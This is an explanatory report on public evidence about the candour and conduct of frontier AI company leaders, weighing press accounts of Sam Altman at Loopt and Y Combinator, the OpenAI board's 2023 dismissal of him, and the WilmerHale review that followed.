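# Public evidence about the honesty and conduct of frontier AI company leaders

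## What candour means and what kinds of evidence exist

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable AI systems. Former colleagues, directors, business rivals, regulators and reporters have made public claims about whether the leaders of these firms tell the truth, keep their promises and accept oversight. The leaders and their defenders have answered many of these claims. The resulting record is large and uneven, and much of it comes from people with a stake in how it is interpreted.

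### The leaders and their posts

This report covers five men. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) covers a conference appearance he made in that role at the start of December. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and founded the company with six other former OpenAI employees. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, after what Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, called the biggest public stock offering ever. Mark Zuckerberg is founder and chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026), he called the launch of the company's first frontier model a milestone.

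The other two leaders' posts or companies changed during 2026. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI. He is also founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and board chairman of the rocket company SpaceX, which acquired xAI with effect from 2 February, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), but "xAI" is still the more convenient name because much of the evidence about Musk predates the change.

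Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and is no longer its chief executive. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced changes at the laboratory on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Complaints about how Google DeepMind operates today are therefore about Kavukcuoglu and Pichai at least as much as Hassabis.

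### Candour, and five ways to fall short of a promise or a fact

Candour means giving people the information they need for their decision, if they are entitled to it. This requires more than avoiding false statements.

Ruth runs a bakery company and reports to a board of three directors. In January she promised the board she would replace the old oven before opening a second shop. On a Monday in May, an inspector fails the oven. That Thursday, the directors meet to decide whether to borrow money for the second shop.

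Suppose a director asks about the inspection and Ruth, who knows the oven failed, replies that it passed. That is a lie, meaning a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. If Ruth had misread the inspector's letter, the same words would be a mistake, and she would owe the board a correction but no apology for dishonesty.

Suppose Ruth instead answers, "The inspector came on Monday, and we've baked every day since." Both statements are true, but the director concludes that the oven passed, as Ruth wanted, so she has deceived the board with a misleading truth.

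Ruth could also say nothing about it if nobody asks. That would be withholding, which means keeping back a fact from someone the speaker knows is entitled to it and needs it. Silence alone is not withholding. Ruth can leave the colour of the new aprons out of her report without wronging anyone, and she can keep her recipes from a rival bakery or a newspaper because neither has a claim to them.

Suppose the loan does go through. In the autumn Ruth opens the second shop with the old oven still in place, and she never mentions what she said in January. She has broken a promise. Whether she also lied depends on what she intended in January, which only she knows.

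In the last version, Ruth tells the directors on Thursday, before the vote, that the oven failed, that it can be repaired for a tenth of the price of a new one, and that she no longer means to replace it. This is an announced change of mind. She has still not kept her word, and anyone who put money into the company because of the January promise has a fair complaint. But the directors can argue with her, refuse the loan or look for another manager. Her announcement is useful mainly because of its timing. A month after the opening, it would have helped the directors far less, since they would have had no decision left to make.

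Some of these versions are much harder to prove than others. To show that Ruth lied, an accuser needs her words, the facts, and some sign that she knew the facts when she spoke. To show that she withheld a fact, the accuser has to establish that Ruth knew it, that the directors did not, and that it mattered to their vote. To show that she broke a promise, the accuser needs two dated texts and a look at the oven. People who argue publicly about executives tend to focus on broken promises because they are easier to prove, although a broken promise reveals less about honesty than a proven lie does.

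### Why a chief executive owes the board candour

A board of directors appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It may meet only a few times a year, and many directors have other jobs. Between meetings, directors know only what they hear from the chief executive and from employees whose careers depend on the chief executive, so they can't oversee what nobody tells them about. Ruth's directors voted for the loan without knowing about the oven, so they based their decision on a false picture of the company.

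The law depends on the same arrangement. Delaware corporate law, which governs Meta and many other large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This rule makes sense only if officers have a duty to report honestly. The word "candour" entered the argument about AI companies in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. That ground is disputed, and Altman returned within days.

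Candour is less useful where directors cannot act on what they learn. SpaceX told prospective investors in June that after its share offering Musk would control the outcome of matters needing shareholder approval, including the election of a majority of the board, through a class of shares with ten votes each. At Meta, a group of Chan Zuckerberg holding companies had about 56.1% of the voting power on 20 October 2026, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). That day they approved a new company charter in writing, without a shareholder meeting. The law required no other shareholder's approval, though a special committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the change. Directors in companies like these can advise, object or resign in public, but they can hardly remove the person who controls the votes.

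The people entitled to candour differ from company to company. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, so its leaders answer to Alphabet's executives and directors. Since November, Amodei has had public shareholders to inform as well as a board. At every company, regulators are entitled to truthful answers, and employees are entitled to know the terms of their own contracts.

### Control-seeking

Control-seeking means trying to gain or keep decision power over a company, or to weaken those who oversee it. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Meta told its shareholders in a public filing that one purpose of the new non-voting shares in its charter was to raise capital and pay employees without diluting existing votes. This keeps decision power where it is, but Meta disclosed the plan and its reasons. A leader who pushes out a critical director on a pretext is also seeking control, but is deceiving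 people in the process.

Control-seeking and dishonesty need separate evidence, because a candid founder may openly want total control, while a habitual liar may want no more power than their current job gives them.

People who study AI-enabled seizures of power, in which one person or a small group would use advanced AI to take control of a country, care about the honesty and conduct of AI company leaders. Seizing power has always required help from soldiers, officials, engineers and clerks, any of whom might refuse or tell others. AI systems that could do their work would remove many of those chances to refuse. The remaining protection would depend heavily on directors, regulators and colleagues finding out early what a leader was doing with the systems, so a leader who withholds information from overseers directly weakens it. How well ordinary business dishonesty predicts anything so extreme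 is a separate and much harder question.

### Conduct and character

Conduct is what a person did on a particular occasion, and character is a lasting disposition that observers infer from conduct. "Ruth told the board on Thursday that the oven had passed inspection" is a claim about conduct, and the minutes of the meeting and the inspector's letter could settle most of it. Calling Ruth a liar is a claim about her character, which no single document could settle.

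Judging a person's character from their conduct requires evidence from several occasions, preferably in different settings and before different audiences, and a comparison with other people in the same position. If most managers with a loan at stake would shade the truth about an oven, Ruth's behaviour on Thursday is much better evidence of how loans affect managers than of her character.

This inference can become circular. Someone who has already decided that Ruth is a liar will hear her next ambiguous sentence as a lie and count it as a second instance, so the pattern grows without new evidence. Avoiding this is tedious, because it requires establishing each incident as if the others had never happened, and only then asking what they add up to.

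American courts are wary of the opposite inference, from character to conduct. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally forbid using a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. To forecast what an AI company leader would do with far more power, one has to infer character from past conduct and then use it to predict conduct in circumstances the leader has never faced.

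### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence make up most of the record. They differ in who checks them and in what they can establish.

- Press account: the reporter and editors check it, sometimes with a lawyer's help. It can establish that people made a claim and, if several of them saw the event, that the event probably happened.
- Board finding: the directors check it themselves or hire a law firm to do so. It can establish what the people with the power to dismiss a leader concluded, and less securely whether they were right.
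- Sworn testimony: opposing lawyers check it by cross-examination, with the threat of a perjury charge in the background. It can establish what a named witness will stand by at personal risk.
- Contemporaneous document, meaning an email, note or message that someone wrote when the events happened and not for the later dispute: the parties to a lawsuit and the court check that it is genuine. It can establish what the writer was saying at the time, before hindsight or legal advice.
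- Verdict or settlement: a judge or jury checks the facts behind a verdict after hearing both sides, and the verdict can establish the specific points the court had to decide. A settlement ends the case without such a decision, often with no admission by anyone, so it can establish the terms and little else.
- Whistleblower disclosure: the agency or legislature that receives it may investigate, or may not. It can establish that an insider was willing to make the charge, and any documents that come with it may prove a good deal more.
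- Comparison of promises with deeds: anyone who has the promise and knows what happened next can check it. It can establish that a leader or company departed from a commitment, but not why.

The list is not a ranking, because a single email can be better proof of what an executive knew than a verdict in a case about something else. But each side in a lawsuit goes through thousands of messages and picks the few that help it.

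Readers tend to infer too much from verdicts. An adjudicated finding is a conclusion on disputed facts that a judge or jury reaches after hearing both sides. An allegation is a claim of misconduct on which no court, regulator or other deciding body has ruled. American civil cases usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. A defendant can also win because the plaintiff sued too late or had no right to sue, and the court may then never have considered whether the disputed statement was true. Such a win is not a finding that the defendant told the truth, and the plaintiff's claim remains an allegation.

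A first-hand account comes from someone who saw or heard the event, and a second-hand account repeats what another person said. Witnesses are independent if their accounts do not rest on each other or on a shared source. Independent witnesses can be hard to count because one person may be the source of several records. Suppose Ruth's head baker reads the inspector's letter, tells a reporter that Ruth knew about the oven, repeats this in a complaint to a regulator and later testifies to it in court. The public record then contains a press account, a whistleblower disclosure and sworn testimony, but all three come from one witness.

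## Press accounts of Sam Altman at Loopt and Y Combinator

Altman ran Loopt and Y Combinator before OpenAI, and people from both have told reporters that colleagues wanted him to leave. Most of these accounts appeared after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, when reporters looked for earlier episodes. The sources were recalling events from between four and about fifteen years earlier, and they knew what the story was about before they spoke. No court or regulator has ruled on any of their claims.

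A press account of someone's conduct typically begins with a person describing an event to a reporter, usually on condition of anonymity. The reporter looks for documents and other witnesses, asks the accused person to respond, and publishes the claims that hold up along with the response. The story attributes the claims to "people familiar with the matter", and readers can't tell whether that means an executive who was in the room or a friend the executive phoned afterwards.

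### Loopt

Altman was a 19-year-old Stanford student when he started Loopt in 2005, and he dropped out to run it. The company made a phone app that let people track their friends on a map. The fullest news report on his time there is the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* (2023). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that a group of senior employees twice urged the board to fire him for what they called deceptive and chaotic behaviour. They complained that he pursued side projects, once moving engineers onto a dating app, and that he sometimes failed to tell the truth. One person described the smaller untruths as paper cuts. At one point the group threatened to leave unless the board removed him. The board kept him, with support from investors at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, whose partner Greg McAdoo was a Loopt director.

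The people who made these appeals and the directors who heard them saw the events first-hand, but none of them describes the appeals under their own name. The Journal quotes only one Loopt executive by name. Mark Jacobstein, the company's former chief operating officer, said that when Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". Jacobstein called this an extraordinary trait for ambitious entrepreneurs, though one that can make people uncomfortable. If he is right, Altman believed some of the statements that colleagues took for lies. Those statements would be mistakes, but a board would still have trouble relying on a chief executive who makes many mistakes of this kind.

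Altman's reply is also second-hand. People familiar with his thinking told the Journal that he doesn't recall employee complaints beyond the normal yearly review of the chief executive. That is weaker than a denial, and it leaves open the possibility that the complaints came up in such a review. Patrick Chung, an early investor who spoke on the record, said he saw in the young Altman an "intensely focused and brilliant person". Chung's praise is first-hand, but it isn't about what Altman told his staff.

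The board's reasons are unclear. Directors may have disbelieved the executives, believed them but considered the untruths trivial, or decided that the startup would be worth less without its founder. Sequoia also had its own reasons to value Altman, who scouted for the firm while running Loopt and helped it make its first investment in Stripe, later one of the most valuable American startups. The Journal offers no evidence that this affected the board. Green Dot, a payments company that Sequoia also backed, bought Loopt in 2012 in a deal that Sequoia's Michael Moritz helped arrange. Minutes of the board meetings or a written complaint would resolve much of the uncertainty, but the Journal quotes neither.

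Later works give much the same account. Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* (2025) presents Loopt as an early sign of later trouble, according to a reader's summary, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*. The summary lists interviews, internal emails and board documents among the book's sources. According to another summary, *"Empire of AI" by Karen Hao*, Hao's 2025 book makes the point that accusations of dishonesty have followed Altman since Loopt. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and used company memos and Slack messages, according to a review in The Nation (2025). But OpenAI was founded three years after Loopt was sold, so working there gave nobody direct knowledge of what happened at Loopt. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation repeated the two appeals and added a senior employee's comparison with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company,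 according to an unsigned digest, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. The employee was describing a blurred line between what Loopt hoped to do and what it claimed to have done.

The four publications may all rely on the same few witnesses. Loopt had few senior executives, any of whom could have spoken to all four, and Hagey is herself a Wall Street Journal reporter. The agreement between the accounts makes it quite likely that the executives appealed to the board, but it is much weaker evidence that what they told the board was correct.

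### Y Combinator

Y Combinator invests in very young companies and advises their founders. Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston, who are married, are two of its four founding partners. Altman was in the first group of founders it funded, in 2005, and Graham made him president in 2014. In the announcement, *Sam Altman for President*, Graham wrote that Altman understood startups better than perhaps anyone he knew, and that recruiting him had taken more than a year. Because Graham chose Altman, anything he says about how the appointment ended also reflects on his own judgement.

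Altman stopped being president of Y Combinator in March 2019. Outsiders knew little about why until November 2023, when the Washington Post published a report that Gulf News also ran, under the title *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. Three anonymous people told the Post that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to dismiss Altman. Graham did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

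A month later Graham did talk to the Journal, and corrected part of the story. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he said, adding that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had agreed immediately. Jessica Livingston, his wife, said he was correct. Both took part in the events and spoke under their own names, so their statements are better evidence of who acted than the Post had, though they don't establish whether Graham took the flight.

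Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He Is Alive* (2026) reprints a longer version that Graham gave in 2024. Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that if he meant to work at OpenAI full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it. Altman agreed. Graham wrote that the founders would have been fine with Altman choosing Y Combinator instead, and "didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other". Altman has likewise said, in public and in depositions, that Y Combinator never fired him.

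The dispute is partly about wording, because a person who must give up one of two jobs can describe the loss as a choice. The factual question is whether Altman could have stayed at Y Combinator. The New Yorker reported that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with him that they complained to Graham, and that Graham later told people Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Altman told the magazine that he did not resist. Graham recalls learning of some partners' unhappiness in a conversation after Altman resigned, which is hard to reconcile with the New Yorker's account unless he has forgotten an earlier complaint. A dated email from a partner could settle when he found out. The magazine cites "contemporaneous materials" for its account, but the passage quotes none that dates the complaint. Graham also told the magazine that the founders had no legal power to fire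 anyone and "all we could do was apply moral pressure", which sounds like more than a neutral offer of a choice between two jobs.

The partners' best-supported complaint about Altman was his absence. Anonymous sources described it to the Post, and the Journal's sources said he was barely present at the firm's headquarters by early 2018. Graham acknowledges that Altman was doing two jobs at once. Divided attention is a fair reason to replace a president, but it is poor evidence of dishonesty because everyone could see that he was absent.

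The complaint about personal investing is less clear. The Post reported a concern that Altman had invested in startups he found through Y Combinator, using a fund he had created with his brother. It said this was unrelated to his removal and that other founders did the same until the organisation limited the practice. The Journal's sources made the more serious claim that Altman kept his own venture firm, Hydrazine, while barring other partners from running funds, including Garry Tan, now Y Combinator's chief executive, and Alexis Ohanian. Tan and Ohanian did not respond to the newspaper, and neither report includes a response from Altman on this point. A dated, written rule, compared with Hydrazine's records, would show whether he exempted himself.

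According to the Journal, Altman proposed moving from president to chairman and announced the change in a post on the firm's website, though the partnership had never agreed to it. In May 2019, according to the New Yorker passage quoted in Daring Fireball, a post about the new president still carried a note that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman of YC". A few months later, someone changed the note to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and later removed that too. A filing with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman says he wasn't aware of this until much later.

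These documents show that Y Combinator's website announced a chairmanship and then withdrew the announcement, but they don't show what Altman believed when he posted it. He may have known that the partners hadn't agreed and hoped to pressure them into agreeing, which would be deception as well as control-seeking. Or he may have mistaken a friendly conversation for agreement. The claim that the partnership never agreed comes from unnamed people, and the filing is even weaker evidence, because whoever prepared it may have copied an old title.

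### How the New Yorker investigation worked

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Altman in the New Yorker in April 2026. Farrow, best known for his reporting on the film producer Harvey Weinstein, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the investigation involved eighteen months of reporting and well over a hundred sources. The pair also obtained internal documents, including memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, and Farrow said he left out some material because Altman's answers persuaded him that it was unfair or sensational.

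In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow found an accumulation of small episodes but no single decisive act. In one minor episode, colleagues understood Altman to be claiming that he was a champion ping-pong player, then discovered that he was among the worst in the office. Altman says he was probably joking. Farrow said most of the people they interviewed felt unable to rely on what Altman told them, but he himself thought that Altman often believes what he is saying and is not a villain.

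Altman attributed the trouble to a wish to please people and avoid conflict. He said this had caused problems earlier in his career and that he had changed. He thus acknowledged a general tendency, but this does not confirm any particular episode.

A hundred people is a lot to interview, but they are not a representative sample, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter who is asking about honesty. Most of the hundred also cannot have seen any given event. Farrow noticed that sources became much more willing to be quoted as the months went by, perhaps because they had seen more or because criticising Altman had become safer.

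The investigation also found that rivals, including intermediaries of Elon Musk, were circulating damaging rumours about Altman's private life. Farrow heard prominent executives repeat one of them as established fact, but he spent months checking it and found no evidence. His checking reflects well on the reporting. But many well-placed people in the industry were repeating a claim none of them could support, and some of their other opinions about Altman may also have come from rumour.

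Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarized the New Yorker article in a few sentences on the day it appeared. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discussed what the article might mean for fraud law and national security. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thought the article did not prove that Altman was generally dishonest, but concluded that he lacked great integrity. Gruber gave weight to a remark by the programmer Aaron Swartz, who was in Altman's Y Combinator group. According to the New Yorker, Swartz told a friend that Altman could never be trusted. Gruber had known Swartz and never knew him to lie, which is a reason to think Swartz meant it. But the quotation includes no incident that anyone could check, and Swartz died in 2013, so he cannot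 be asked what he had seen.

### One remark, step by step

The most quoted line about Altman's time at Y Combinator is one the New Yorker attributes to Graham: "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham answered on X after publication, and Daring Fireball reprints his posts. On his account, the remark travelled like this:

1. Altman, as president, told Graham and others that all the partners were happy. Graham witnessed this himself.
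2. After Altman resigned, a partner told Graham that he and some other partners had been unhappy. For the others' feelings, Graham had only this partner's word.
3. Graham replied that Altman "was either out of touch or lying to us". He was drawing an inference, and he left open the possibility of an honest mistake.
4. The version that reached the New Yorker was that Altman had been lying "all the time". The innocent explanation had disappeared, along with the subject of the partners' happiness, and a single doubtful assurance had become a habit.
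5. The magazine placed the line at the end of a paragraph about why Altman left, so it looked like the reason for his removal. The paragraph did include Altman's denial and Graham's public statements.
6. An unsigned digest, *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, kept the quotation and dropped both men's denials. Someone who reads only that learns that Altman's own mentor called him a constant liar.

Graham's version may be wrong. He was recalling a conversation from years before and had an obvious reason to soften it. The New Yorker also referred to "colleagues", while he remembers one partner, so he may have made the harsher remark on another occasion. A note made at the time by one of those colleagues would be stronger evidence than anyone's memory.

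Graham also wrote that every president of Y Combinator tends to tell the founders that the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor was mistaken about it too. If so, the job explains Altman's assurance to the founders better than his character does, even if Graham did use the harsher words.

Graham is not a disinterested witness, though. Gruber (2026) later reported, from one unnamed source, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which is worth more than $5 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. He argued that the New Yorker should have disclosed this stake when it quoted Graham. Gruber wrote that Graham personally had billions at stake, but the 0.6% belongs to the firm, and Gruber gave no figure for Graham's share. Even a small part of it would give Graham a motive to speak well of Altman. Graham has repeatedly posted denials that he removed Altman, but as Gruber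 pointed out, those posts stopped short of calling Altman honest.

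## The OpenAI board's 2023 finding and the review that followed

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors went further than Altman's critics at Loopt and Y Combinator had by announcing a conclusion about his honesty and dismissing him for it. They had dealt with him directly, some of them for years, so their conclusion carries more weight than an anonymous complaint. But they both made the accusation and judged it, and nobody else reviewed it before they decided.

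At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board was responsible for putting its mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of profit. Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. They held no shares in the company, according to OpenAI (2023), so they had nothing obvious to gain from removing its chief executive.

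### What the directors had to go on

Toner explained the directors' reasons in detail in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. The directors had tried to set up procedures to keep themselves better informed. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives told them about their own experiences with Altman. The executives said they couldn't trust him, complained of a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and saw no point in giving him feedback. They also sent screenshots and other documents.

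The two appear to have been Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whose memo and evidence came out in later litigation. A report on that litigation, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, describes their complaint much more mildly, as one about a "conflict-averse management style". Toner said the executives had since tried to play down what they told the board.

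Sutskever supplied part of the evidence and then voted on it, so his vote was not an independent check. Murati had a possible motive because she became interim chief executive when Altman left, but she began trying to bring him back almost at once.

The directors talked it over for several weeks and told almost nobody except their lawyers. Toner said they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he suspected anything. The secrecy may have been necessary to reach a vote, but it meant they decided without hearing his answer. Toner thought they had heard enough answers already, because Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation". But an honest chief executive would also offer innocuous explanations, and a board that has stopped listening to them can no longer tell an honest chief executive from a dishonest one.

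### The statement and the days after it

The board's public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. It mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no examples of his lack of candor. The wording could cover lies, misleading truths or withheld information, so readers could not tell whether the directors had caught him in a serious deception or had tired of late and incomplete reports. When Toner left the board, she wrote in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

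Sutskever told Altman of the dismissal on a video call. Brockman lost his post as chairman the same day and quit the company in protest. Emmett Shear soon replaced Murati as interim chief executive, and the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner and investor, had received no advance warning. On the Monday it announced that it had hired Altman to lead an AI group, and it was ready to take the rest of the staff too. This offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave, since they had somewhere to go together. In a message to employees after his return, which OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for being prepared to welcome everyone.

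Many of them did threaten it in an open letter. Bret Taylor, who became chairman of the new board, later said that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, asked for Altman's reinstatement and the directors' resignation. Murati signed first and Sutskever also signed, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's book.

On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed, and Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft received a seat as a non-voting observer. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the later trial for The Verge, Microsoft had also suggested directors during the crisis, but OpenAI accepted only one of the suggestions, well afterwards.

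Toner offered several explanations for the letter. She said employees had heard that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately with a board of his choosing. Some expected to make a lot of money from a coming sale of employee shares, she said, and others wanted to keep their teams and jobs. She also said some were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Those reports were second-hand, and Toner could not know what most of the signatories were thinking. Many may have considered Altman good at his job. Nearly all signed without having seen the directors' evidence.

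Sutskever and Murati had seen it and had provided some of it themselves. Their signatures could mean that they no longer believed their own complaints, or that they still believed them but thought a collapse of the company would be worse. Sutskever said within days that he regretted his part in the dismissal. By 2026 he was standing by his part in court, and he said of OpenAI that he "didn't want it to be destroyed", as reported in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He, at least, could want Altman back without believing that Altman had been candid.

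### Toner's four examples and the replies

Toner waited until OpenAI's investigation had closed before giving examples, and she said there were others she couldn't share. OpenAI's main response was a statement from Taylor, read out in full on the podcast. He said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues", cited the investigation and the employees' support for Altman, and did not address any of the four examples. Taylor and Summers went further in The Economist, in a reply to an article by Toner and McCauley. They did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI, and wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

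That evidence is first-hand, but it covers a different period. A chief executive who has just been fired for allegedly lacking candour, and then reinstated, has a strong reason to keep the next board well informed.

Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She repeated this under oath in a 2026 deposition for Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Lopatto's report of the testimony, Toner said she had not been surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, also testified that the board was concerned about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her account agrees with Toner's, though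 she is not a neutral witness because she now works for Musk's company Neuralink.

Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. In effect, they argued that the launch looked too minor to report to the board, which does not contradict Toner. This is a fair point about Altman's intentions, since failing to report a launch can look like an obvious omission only after the product becomes famous. But directors could still reasonably expect the company to tell them about a new public product, so the reply is a weaker defence of how OpenAI kept them informed. The episode is better evidence of poor communication than of deliberate concealment.

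Toner said Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, while repeatedly presenting himself as an independent board member with no financial interest in OpenAI. He had given up control of the fund a month before she spoke, according to *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024). Altman testified in 2026 that he had been the fund's general partner, the role that controls such a fund, only temporarily. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI shares, and that he never received any money from the fund.

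If that is right, he had little to gain personally from the arrangement. But it was for the directors to judge whether it compromised his independence, and they could not do so if they did not know about it. His explanation covers why he held the position and whether he profited, but not whether he told them.

As her third example, Toner said that Altman had, on multiple occasions, given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes were working. She did not name a process or date a conversation. Without Altman's exact words, an outsider can't tell whether he was lying or mistaken. Several errors that all made the processes look better would be more suspicious than errors in both directions, but Toner did not give enough detail to show which kind he made.

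Taylor answered that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about "product safety or security". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, objected in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor was rebutting something the old board had never alleged. The directors had complained about candour. Marcus is right to distinguish safety from candour, because a board can think a company's products are safe enough and still object to being misinformed about how the company checks them.

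The last example began with a research paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023. It compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Altman had an understandable complaint about a director who published such a paper, and he could have openly asked the board to remove her. Toner alleged that he instead lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also said that the paper had nothing to do with his dismissal, and that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him.

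Toner was not part of the conversations at issue. The Wall Street Journal reported that several directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one of them with the false impression that another wanted Toner gone. McCauley later testified that he had misrepresented her view in this way. She knew her own view of Toner's place on the board, but only Altman and the director he spoke to could know firsthand what he had said. Such conversations are easy to misunderstand, especially if Altman mixed his own opinion with a guess about McCauley's. Taylor's statement did not address the episode.

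It is still the most serious of the four because, if it is true, Altman was both seeking control and being deceptive. The ChatGPT example involved no attempt to change the board and may not have involved any wish to deceive.

Toner's account of what the board did and did not hear deserves more trust than her account of Altman's earlier career, because she was less careful about events she had not witnessed. On the podcast, she cited press reports that Y Combinator had fired him, a claim Paul Graham had already disputed the previous December.

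### The WilmerHale review

The new board had promised an independent review when Altman returned. A special committee of Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Ronan Farrow told The Verge that the departing directors had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving.

The committee was in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and concluding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis they had come to end. Farrow described them as directors Altman had helped install. Taylor and Summers wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both descriptions may be accurate, because each side in the negotiation had to agree to their appointment.

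WilmerHale examined the events around the dismissal, the management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and other issues it found during the review. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. Taylor and Summers said that Toner and McCauley had both provided ample input.

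The summary contains conclusions that each side can use:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company.
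- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his seat as a director.

OpenAI published a summary of about 800 words but no report. The summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust or what the lawyers had concluded about each of the directors' complaints. OODA Loop (2024) said the lawyers had submitted a report, but Farrow said he and Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. If he is right, there may be no full report for OpenAI to release.

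Accounts differ on who heard the briefings. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. A written report would have made the question much less important, because later directors could have read it.

The finding that the November statement "accurately recounted" the board's "rationales" means that the directors gave their real reasons for dismissing the chief executive. It rules out a hidden motive, such as alarm over a technical breakthrough, which was a popular theory at the time. It does not establish whether those reasons were well founded, because a board could accurately recount its reasons even if it was sincerely mistaken in concluding that its chief executive was not candid.

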